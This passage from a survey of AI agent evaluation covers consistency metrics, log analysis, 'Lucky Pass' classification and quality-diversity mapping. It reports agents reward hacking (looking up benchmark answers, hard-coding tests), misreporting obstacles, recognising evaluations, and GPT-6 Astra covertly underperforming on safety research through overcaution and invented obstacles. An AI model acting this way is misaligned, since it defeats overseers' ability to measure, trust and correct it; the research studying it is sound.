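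The other correction concerns GAIA. Agents could previously find the answers in a file and in copies of the benchmark on the web, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. The Princeton team fixed these leaks, which can raise consistency as well as accuracy because an agent that looks up the answer each time will be right each time.

More recent models can have much steadier outcomes. GPT-6 Astra's results in the desktop experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues correspond to an outcome consistency of about 0.97. Its behaviour varied more than its outcomes, with a resource consistency of 0.72 on the film-title task, calculated from the number of action batches alone.

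### Separating a change of actions from a change of order

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when they reword a task or alter its environment. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) also examines how such changes affect behaviour. It distinguishes composition drift, a change in which actions the agent takes, from ordering drift, a change in their order.

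For final results, they use a U-statistic, which is an average of some function over all pairs in a sample. Here the function is the similarity k between two outputs, y_i and y_j. For one original run and n runs of altered versions of the task,

$$U_n = \binom{n+1}{2}^{-1}\sum_{0 \le i < j \le n} k(y_i, y_j)$$

In the experiments, k is 1 if both runs pass or both fail, and 0 otherwise. When all the runs use the same version of the task, 2U − 1 is an unbiased estimate of (2p − 1)², so it avoids the inflation in the Princeton score. Raj and colleagues test the hypothesis that the agent is perfectly consistent. A single disagreement is enough to refute this hypothesis, so the test is weak, and the size of U is more informative than its statistical significance.

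Their test for trajectories allows for the variation that was there already. It compares runs of the original task, τ and τ′, with runs of the altered task, τ̃ and τ̃′, using the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(\tau,\tau')] + E[k(\tilde\tau,\tilde\tau')] - 2E[k(\tau,\tilde\tau)]$$

If the average similarity is 0.8 both within each set of runs and between the sets, the result is 0, because the alteration has added nothing to the usual variation. If the similarity between the sets drops to 0.5, the result is 0.6.

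The similarity function, or kernel, determines which kind of drift the test can detect. A kernel built from the Jensen–Shannon divergence responds only to action frequencies, so it detects composition drift. To detect ordering drift, Raj and colleagues propose the global alignment kernel, which sums over every possible alignment of two sequences, giving more weight to those that need fewer edits. They don't convert edit distance directly into a kernel because the test requires a positive definite kernel, and the result may not be one. An order-sensitive kernel also responds to changes in composition, so identifying ordering drift requires measuring with both kernels.

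Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and Kimi-K2, a Moonshot model, in the OpenHands harness. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, from Spider2-DBT, which involves transforming databases, and from BFCL, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly. They ran each version of a task three times.

Rewording the instructions had a limited effect, with pass-or-fail agreement mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Some changes to the environment had a much larger effect. In one, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the instructions. In another, it had to work with XML instead of JSON, both common formats for structured data. The scores below are similarities, so 1 means no difference.

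| Change | Agent | Action frequencies | Action order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker (SWE-bench Verified) | Codex with GPT-5-mini | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| Issue tracker (SWE-bench Verified) | OpenHands with Kimi-K2 | 0.931 | 0.549 |
| XML (BFCL) | OpenHands with Kimi-K2 | 0.601 | 0.571 |

With the issue tracker, Kimi-K2's accuracy was only 25.3%. Raj and colleagues interpret the scores as ordering drift, meaning that both agents used much the same tools as before but in a different order. But unaltered runs also differ in order, so an order score of 0.549 does not by itself show how much the issue tracker contributed to the difference.

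Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% with XML, and both its choice of actions and their order changed. The model wrote malformed XML, with mismatched tags and missing brackets, although identical function calls succeeded in JSON. Raj and colleagues could tell from the low scores that the agent's behaviour had changed, but they had to examine its output to find out why.

They also calculated versions of the order score that give more weight to differences late in a run. They reasoned that an agent often explores at the start, whereas variation near the end suggests it is unsure how to finish. When they shuffled the column headers in the Spider2-DBT databases, the differences between Codex runs occurred on average 22% of the way through, and exponential weighting raised the order score from 0.646 to 0.711. For OpenHands, the differences occurred on average 48% of the way through, and the weighting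 lowered the score from 0.431 to 0.377. Early differences can still be harmful, though, as the first searches in the Django example show.

Raj and colleagues also tried to group the runs into strategies, but found that tool names were not detailed enough. Two runs can call the same tool with the same main arguments and differ only in whether they fill in an optional argument.

### Consistently wrong, or usefully varied

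An agent can be highly consistent and still perform poorly. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku had an outcome consistency of 0.84 with an accuracy of 12.9%. Another agent in the Princeton University table had the same outcome consistency with an accuracy of 79.2%. Codex had a frequency score of 0.96 to 0.98 on Spider2-DBT, but Raj and colleagues conclude that its answers there were consistently wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that consistent failures are easier to manage. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its operator can identify them, look for the cause and add safeguards. This argument is good when the agent acts without supervision, but weaker when someone can check several attempts and keep the best. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent run will succeed at least once in ten runs 89% of the time, whereas extra runs don't help with a task it always fails.

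Another objection is that separate measures of consistency will become redundant as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would have perfectly consistent outcomes, but they expect harder benchmarks to keep agents from reaching it. GPT-6 Astra's desktop results come close to perfect accuracy on an existing benchmark, yet the film-title runs took different amounts of work even though they all succeeded. An agent with perfect accuracy could therefore still behave inconsistently.

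Rabanser and colleagues also agree that more consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent that explores several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles or find a more efficient method. Training for consistency may conflict with the exploration that leads to new strategies. They recommend that evaluators of open-ended creative work consider leaving trajectory consistency out of the total score and using it only for diagnosis.

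These concessions limit the claim. Inconsistent behaviour is a defect in its own right when someone needs the process to be repeatable, as a compliance auditor does. For other users, the case against it has to depend on its consequences, including whether varied behaviour is associated with failure. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much autonomy it has. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's odd suggestion before it takes effect, but nobody reviews the decisions of an unattended customer-service agent.

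### Averaging behaviour and outcomes together

Rabanser and colleagues combine their measures in two steps. The consistency score is the average of outcome consistency, trajectory consistency and resource consistency, where trajectory consistency is itself the average of the frequency and order scores:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}} = \frac{1}{3}\left(C_{\text{out}} + \frac{C_{\text{traj}}^{d} + C_{\text{traj}}^{s}}{2} + C_{\text{res}}\right)$$

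Overall reliability is then the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Action order therefore makes up one eighteenth of the total. If an agent's order score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, its overall reliability would fall by only about 0.02.

The combined consistency score can also hide opposite patterns. Two agents in the GAIA table both have a score of 0.76:

| Accuracy | Outcome | Action frequencies | Action order | Resources | Combined consistency |
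|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30.8% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The more accurate agent varies less in its results but more in its procedure. An auditor and a customer could reasonably disagree about which agent is more consistent.

Some of the measures overlap. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks that adopts the same scheme, suggests that agents with consistent trajectories will probably use resources consistently too. The GAIA results support this, with a correlation of about 0.7 between the order and resource scores of the 15 agents. The correlation between order and outcome scores is only about 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few agents. Consistent behaviour is therefore a poor predictor of consistent results on GAIA, and averaging the two scores loses information that only the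 pair provides.

Rabanser and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual measures, and they leave safety out of the total because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. Averaging over pairs of runs can hide a rare departure from procedure in the same way. If 99 runs of a customer-service task follow the same ten steps and one run skips the identity check, the order score for that task is 0.998.

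## The view that equal scores can hide unequal conduct

An agent that looks up the answer key on every run will have a high success rate and near-perfect consistency. An evaluator who saw only those two figures would have no reason to object, but few people would want to rely on that agent for work without an answer key. Some researchers therefore judge how an agent reached its result, as well as whether the result was right and whether repeated runs agree.

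### Different routes to one score

In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) borrow the term equifinality (different routes to the same end) from the behavioural sciences. Their first example is two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats.

They then describe two agents that have to fix a bug, where success means passing all the supplied tests. Agent A writes special cases for the inputs that fail. Agent B works out what kind of input triggers the bug and changes the algorithm. Both score 1, but Agent A's code will probably fail on the next input of the same kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, lists hard-coded test solutions like Agent A's among the ways current agents often cheat.

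Cherep and colleagues also state the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of an agent π, and φ(π) a property that matters to the evaluator, such as robustness. The score does not identify the property if there are two agents for which

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test is a function B, computed from trajectories, whose value differs whenever φ differs. For the bug, Cherep and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the code change and the complexity of its control structure. They also imagine a customer-service agent that immediately offers compensation to keep customers satisfied. An evaluator could give this agent harder complaints and see whether its conversations change.

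The definition is one-sided because it allows B to differ between equally robust agents too. Even the position of the first differing token might satisfy it, so a useful test must also be unaffected by differences that don't matter.

This problem predates language models. Cherep and colleagues cite a robotics study in which a controller that could only switch its motors fully on or fully off matched ordinary controllers on standard benchmarks. Such switching can damage a real machine, but the benchmark scores did not include wear.

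Proponents of this view do not want to replace scores, which are sufficient when they identify the property of interest. They argue that even people who care only about results have reason to examine an agent's process, because it is often the best evidence of what results the agent will get under new conditions. They also acknowledge that a reviewer could find the difference between the two bug fixes in the finished code, without reading either trajectory.

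### The case for reading logs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) go further in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, arguing that three inferences people draw from a benchmark score can each be wrong without any change in the score: that the agent has a certain ability, that this ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy.

A score may overstate or understate an agent's ability. Some coding agents have copied the correct patch from a project's version history, which included later versions of the code. Reviewers at NIST, the US standards agency, read transcripts and found agents on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, using information they would not have had in the real situation. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made one Claude model look 16% less capable than it was.

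A real ability may also be less useful than the score suggests. In a study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the passing SWE-bench solutions. And the score does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. An agent that makes a small syntax error and an agent that deletes an entire branch of a project both get 0.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that better benchmarks would be enough, and they reply that designers cannot foresee every exploit. The second is that only outcomes matter, and they reply that some threats cannot show up in outcomes. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it. The third is that log analysis is itself imperfect. They accept this, but argue that log analysis provides information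 that scores cannot, at a much lower cost than more runs.

The reply about deception best supports the word "necessary", because no change to the tests would reveal what the agent had considered. This depends on the agent's reasoning appearing in the log. The reply about exploits supports only the claim that evaluators may need logs to discover a new exploit. Once they have found it, they can often block it, for example by removing later versions from the project's history.

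### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contained

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide some of the evidence for this argument in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000, and then used language models to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks.

Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and looked up the answer instead of solving the task. In airline tasks from τ-bench, agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kirgis and colleagues add that agents in the same project refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. A score of 0 does not distinguish an agent that charged the wrong card from one that declined to make the booking.

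Other findings concerned the evaluation itself. One harness for τ-bench leaked data to the agent, so Kapoor and colleagues had to exclude its results after paying for the runs. In AssistantBench, agents are told not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but did not answer because it was unsure the information was sufficient. Its score on those tasks partly reflected how it interpreted the instruction.

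A few confirmed cases are enough for these findings to show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is among successful runs. Measuring that requires assessing every run by the same rule.

### Sorting 1,136 passing runs

Priyam Sahoo and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Illinois attempted this for coding agents with *AgentLens*, a framework that shares its name with the benchmark mentioned earlier. They started with 2,614 runs by eight older models, all in the OpenHands harness, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their method needs at least five passing runs of a task, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs (1,136 passing and 679 failing).

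The first step is to label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). Fixed rules assign the labels, taking into account what the agent has already done, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. Five software engineers and two language models labelled a sample of 200 actions, and at least five of the seven chose the same label for 96% of them. The rules matched the annotators' consensus 93.8% of the time.

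The method then builds a reference for each task by merging five passing runs into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs share a path from the start for as long as their steps are equivalent, and the graph branches where they diverge. Two searches with different tools count as equivalent if their search terms are similar enough, and two edits count as equivalent if they change overlapping parts of the same file. The method never scores a run against a reference that includes that run.

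Each run then receives a score out of 100:

$$q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O$$

C is the share of steps in the closest reference path that the run also contains. S is the share of the reference's stages that the run matched, W is how similar the run's order of stages is to the reference's, and A is how well the individual steps align with the reference. O is 100 for a run that passed and 0 for one that failed.

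H is the run's coherence. If a run has f forward moves between stages, b backward moves and r blind retries among T transitions, then

$$H = 100 \times \frac{f}{f+b} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

If we ignore a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a run that explores, edits and tests without going back scores 100. A run with six forward moves, two backward moves and three blind retries among twelve transitions scores 56. Returning to the code after running a test counts as a backward move, even though a careful programmer does this whenever a test fails.

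Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid, and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky.

### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

A decision tree, again using fixed rules, divides the 122 Lucky Passes into five kinds.

| Kind | Runs | Share | Average steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
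| Minimal and unverified: a quick fix that the agent never tests | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 | 34,000 |
| Brute-force convergence: repeated attempts until one works | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation: a partial fix that the tests accept | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration: a long, unfocused search | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid: a sound approach unlike the reference | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 | 233,000 |

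The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes. GPT-4.1 produced 18 of the brute-force passes and all five with excessive exploration. In one of those five, it made a one-line fix to Django and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43, then kept reading directories until step 100. That run used 2.62 million tokens. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex together accounted for 26 of the 41 incomplete implementations.

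Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the range with one task from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. GPT-4o scored 88 on a run in which it found the faulty call, corrected it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. Opus 4.6 scored 33 for an edit that it did not check. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 32 after it wrote a script to reproduce the bug but did not edit the library. GPT-4.1 scored 22 after it spent 34 steps reading and searching and also made no edit.

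The last two runs should not have passed, because an agent that leaves the library unchanged should fail the fail-to-pass tests and score 0. Either the grading was wrong or an edit is missing from the log. Calling these runs weak successes hides a probable fault in the evaluation, although the trajectories were needed to reveal it. The same task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes.

Some of the warning signs that Sahoo and colleagues associate with luck are also common in good runs. Regression loops, in which an agent undoes its own progress, occurred in 47.6% of Ideal runs but only 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries occurred in 44.5% of Ideal runs and 39.3% of Lucky ones. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this pattern to Ideal runs, which tend to be longer and more thorough. The clearest difference is that blind retries wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the Lucky runs that had them, compared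 with 2.7 in the Ideal ones. Sahoo and colleagues also list missing verification as a fault in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but in 65 of those 122 runs the agent verified its work at least once, though less than in the reference runs.

### How the model rankings change

The table ranks the eight models by pass rate and by quality, which is the average score q of a model's passing runs. The last column covers only the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once.

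| Model | Pass rate (rank) | Quality (rank) | Lucky share of passes | Lucky share, 22 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 15.3% | 11.3% |
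| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 18.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 23.2% | 21.4% |

No model has the same rank on both measures. The top two models swap places, and the order below them changes a great deal, with GPT-4o rising from last to third. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.07.

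The quality ranking uses only passing runs, so it compares the models on different sets of tasks. GPT-4o passed about a third of its runs, and those might look tidy because the tasks were easier. Sahoo and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison on the 22 shared tasks, and the order of all eight models stayed the same. Across all 47 tasks, they also found no correlation between a task's difficulty and the quality of its passing runs. These checks answer most of the objection, but the shared tasks do not cover the full range of difficulty, and a model may have one passing run on a shared task where another has several.

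Including the failed runs does not change GPT-4o's position much. It falls to fourth, behind Opus 4.6, but only because q includes 10 points for passing and Opus 4.6 passes more often. Without those points, GPT-4o averages 49.3 over all runs and Opus 4.6 averages 45.8.

### How much the outcome shapes the quality score

Outcome leakage occurs when information about the result enters what should be a description of behaviour, and here it happens in several ways. The most obvious is the 10 points for passing. They raise every passing run's score equally, so they can't change the order of those runs, but they do affect how many fall below the cutoff of 47. A passing run is Lucky only if its other components total less than 37 out of 90. If Sahoo and colleagues had dropped the outcome, rescaled the rest to 100 and kept the cutoff at 47, the limit would have been 42.3 out of 90, and more runs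 might have counted as Lucky.

The cutoff also comes from outcomes. Sahoo and colleagues use a second formula, the combined score, to test whether their measures separate passing runs from failing ones. They chose its weights by searching for the combination that best separated passes from failures in 278 pilot runs. The best threshold for dividing the two groups was 46.4. They rounded this up to 47 and applied it to q, even though q has different components and weights. A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a passing run whose measurements resemble those of failing runs.

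With its weights fixed, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time on the new tasks. A simpler method, which compared each run with the most similar passing run, did so about 81% of the time. Both results show that the measures help distinguish passes from failures, but not that they measure good practice. The annotators' high agreement doesn't validate the tiers either, because they labelled single actions rather than whole runs. Sahoo and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model learns more from Ideal runs than from a random selection of passing runs.

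The reference contains only passing runs, and resemblance to it supplies 65 of the 90 points in q that don't depend directly on the outcome. An agent that takes a sound but unusual route loses many of those points. In one run on Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored 37 and counts as Lucky because it matched only 11.3% of the reference path. Still, about 53% of passing runs were coherent but differed from the reference, and most of these were Solid. Leaving out the 15 divergent but valid runs lowers the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and does not change the order of the models by Lucky share.

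The choice of reference runs has a larger effect. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references without runs by the model under examination, the Lucky share was 8.3%. It rose to 9.2% when they also excluded Lucky Passes from the references. The three leading models changed places under different selections, but the order of the other five stayed the same. The evidence that models differ is therefore better than the evidence for any exact percentage of lucky successes.

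### Whether better tests would be enough

A defender of outcome scores could reply that many Lucky Passes are failures that the tests missed. Sahoo and colleagues trace 41 of the 122 to incomplete fixes that passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the problem. If stricter tests failed all 41, the Lucky share of passes would drop from 10.7% to 7.4%. Such tests would also make the pass rate more accurate, while describing the agent's behaviour would not.

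The figure of 41 is uncertain, though. The decision tree classifies a fix as incomplete when the run overlaps too little with the reference, and nobody inspects the patch. The GPT-5.3-Codex run that never edited the Requests library is in this group.

Better tests of the patch would not lower the score of an agent that reached a correct fix after dozens of blind attempts. Whether an agent's conduct matters depends on the user. Someone who pays for tokens has reason to care about brute-force passes, which cost 25 times as much on average as the minimal and unverified ones. A programmer who always runs the tests before accepting a change may be happy with the minimal passes, which are the cheapest of all.

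Hidden tests can also catch an agent that writes special cases for the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting this on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Better tests and attention to behaviour therefore catch many of the same cases of this kind of cheating, but a test of the finished program cannot detect misconduct that leaves the program correct.

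### Cheating rates across agents

In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, reward hacking (passing a check without doing the task). According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

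The check's verdicts could not have produced these rates, because a successful cheat passes the check. Detecting cheats requires examining what the agent did or what it changed. In its evaluations, UK AISI does this with a language model that reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning. UK AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Reading the agent's reasoning alone would miss more. In a benchmark that MIRI cites, only 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale.

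Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that had 100 a day and cheated on 0.8% of them would cheat nearly once a day on average. This assumes that agents cheat as often in ordinary work as they do in 25 test scenarios, which may not hold for models that recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, so a low cheating rate does not guarantee honest reports.

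### Covertly worse work on safety research

OpenAI's November 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra describes a fault that was mostly not visible even in trajectories. IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* dates the first signs to August, when OpenAI staff noticed that the model added needless preconditions to safety research, abandoned working solutions and described obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. Most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the report as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

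OpenAI then wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

OpenAI could detect this problem from outcome scores because it had a matched task for comparison. Without it, a score of 10% on the safety tasks would have looked like limited ability. But OpenAI could not tell from the scores whether the model had refused openly, withheld help covertly or done something else. To investigate, it removed groups of runs one after another, based on what their logs contained.

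| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

Open refusals accounted for about one point of the gap, and stated intentions to withhold help accounted for only 0.3 points. Most of the gap disappeared only when OpenAI also removed every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poorer work but does not prove they caused it, because runs with doubts may differ in other ways. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits OpenAI's view that excessive caution is the simplest explanation. OpenAI found no evidence in the reasoning that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives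 the model had not written down.

On the matched tasks, Astra completed more than a third less of the work when a task looked like safety research. In logs of its employees' everyday use, OpenAI found explicit decisions to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of comparable capabilities tasks, so anyone who had only those logs would have concluded that the problem was very rare.

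## The view that varied behaviour should be mapped

An agent that solves a task in 28 of 50 runs has a pass rate of 56%. It may use one strategy that works slightly more than half the time, or two strategies, one that nearly always works and one that nearly always fails. If it uses two, its developers could raise the pass rate by steering it towards the better one, but only if they know that both exist. On this view, an evaluator should therefore record how often the agent uses each strategy and how well each one works.

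The approach comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods that make random changes to candidate designs, test the results and build on the better ones. An ordinary search returns the best design it finds, while a quality-diversity search returns a large collection of good designs that differ in ways the user has specified. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that testing a candidate in such a search gives two results. The fitness is a number for how well the candidate solves the problem, and the behaviour descriptor is a list of numbers for how it does so. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the energy it saves and the descriptor the path it takes. Fitness corresponds to the outcome score of an agent's run, and the descriptor to the record of its behaviour. With both, an engineer can learn that one feature of a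 design has no effect on its fitness, or that another has to stay below some threshold.

### MAP-Elites step by step

In 2011, Lehman and Stanley proposed that candidates should compete only with others that behave similarly, since a single contest for speed would never preserve the fastest of each kind of creature. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, turned this idea into a simpler method called MAP-Elites. To find fast robots of many shapes, it works as follows:

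1. The user chooses a fitness measure, here speed, and a few descriptors, such as height and weight.
2. The user divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Together these form a grid, in which each cell stands for one kind of robot, such as tall and light.
3. The program generates some random designs, tests them and places each in the cell that matches its height and weight.
4. The program picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design in it and tests the copy.
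5. If the copy belongs in an empty cell, the program stores it there. If the cell already has a design, the program keeps the faster of the two.

The program repeats the last two steps until it runs out of time. A slow robot survives as long as no faster one has the same height and weight. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* that the program rewards new behaviour when a cell is empty and performance when it is occupied, so the two aims cannot conflict.

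Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that recognise patterns, using the networks' connection cost and modularity as descriptors. It filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary search. It also found a better single network, even though that was the ordinary search's only goal. Mouret and Clune think this is because the best networks evolve from worse ones, which an ordinary search discards. These were preliminary results from an early draft.

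### Coverage and QD-score on a small grid

Suppose an engineer uses MAP-Elites to look for good instructions for a coding agent. The fitness is the share of hidden tests that the agent's patch passes. The descriptors are how many files the agent reads before its first edit and how many times it runs the project's own tests. After the search, the best candidate in each cell has this fitness:

| Files read | No test runs | 1–2 test runs | 3 or more |
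|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | empty |
| 3–9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 or more | empty | 0.6 | empty |

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cells that are filled and the QD-score as the sum of the fitnesses in the grid. Here coverage is 6/9, or 0.67, and the QD-score is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.9. A new candidate with a fitness of 0.3 in the bottom right cell would raise coverage to 0.78 and the QD-score to 4.2. A candidate with a fitness of 0.85 in the middle cell would change neither, because that cell already holds a candidate with a higher fitness.

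The definitions vary, so a figure is hard to interpret without its formula. Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, so if one of the three empty cells were unreachable, coverage would be 6/8, or 0.75. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales the fitnesses so that the worst in the collection counts as 0 and the best as 1, which would make the QD-score 3.0.

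Like the combined consistency score, the QD-score mixes behaviour and outcome. Nine filled cells with an average fitness of 0.43 would have the same QD-score as the six in the table, which average 0.65.

### From searching for designs to describing runs

Researchers already use these grids for results that MAP-Elites did not produce. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes filling a "pseudo-archive" with the output of a random search and a conventional optimiser, and *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does much the same with methods that have no grid. Both papers use the grids to compare search methods, so the best candidate in each cell is what matters.

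Someone who wants to know how an existing agent behaves needs other information. Suppose the coding agent runs 50 times on one task with the same instructions, and each run passes or fails. The table gives the number of runs in each cell and how many passed.

| Files read | No test runs | 1–2 test runs | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 8 | no runs |
| 3–9 | 1 of 4 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 4 |
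| 10 or more | no runs | 1 of 2 | no runs |

If the evaluator kept only the best run in each cell, all six filled cells would have a fitness of 1, some of them perhaps by luck. The cell with 1 success in 12 runs would look as good as the cell with 18 in 20. The counts show that the agent reads little and tests nothing in 24% of its runs, and rarely succeeds in those runs.

The number of visits and the success rate together explain the pass rate. If w_c is the share of runs in cell c and p_c is the success rate there, then

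$$\text{pass rate} = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

which comes to 28/50, or 56%, in this example. A change in the agent can therefore raise its pass rate by making it better at some strategy or by making it choose a good strategy more often. A pass rate alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of improvement.

Empty cells also need a different interpretation. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty in a search because no such design is possible or because the search failed to find one. In a description of runs, the agent may not have behaved that way yet. Fifty runs have a 36% chance of missing a cell that the agent visits in 2% of runs.

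### Measuring how varied the runs are

Coverage counts a cell visited once the same as a cell visited twenty times. If ten runs split 5, 3 and 2 over three strategies, for example, coverage counts three strategies and ignores the split. Other measures account for how evenly the runs are spread or how far apart they are.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict which strategy the next run will use. If p_s is the share of runs that use strategy s, then

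$$H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$$

For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Nats are unintuitive to most people, so it helps to convert the entropy into the effective number of strategies, e^H, which is the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy. Here it is about 2.8.

Mean pairwise distance compares the runs directly. For n runs with a distance d(i, j) between each pair,

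$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

If the distance is 1 for different strategies and 0 for the same one, this is again the share of mixed pairs, here 31 of 45, or 0.69. The table shows how the measures change with other splits.

| Split of ten runs | Strategies seen | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
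| 5, 3, 2 | 3 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 0.73 |

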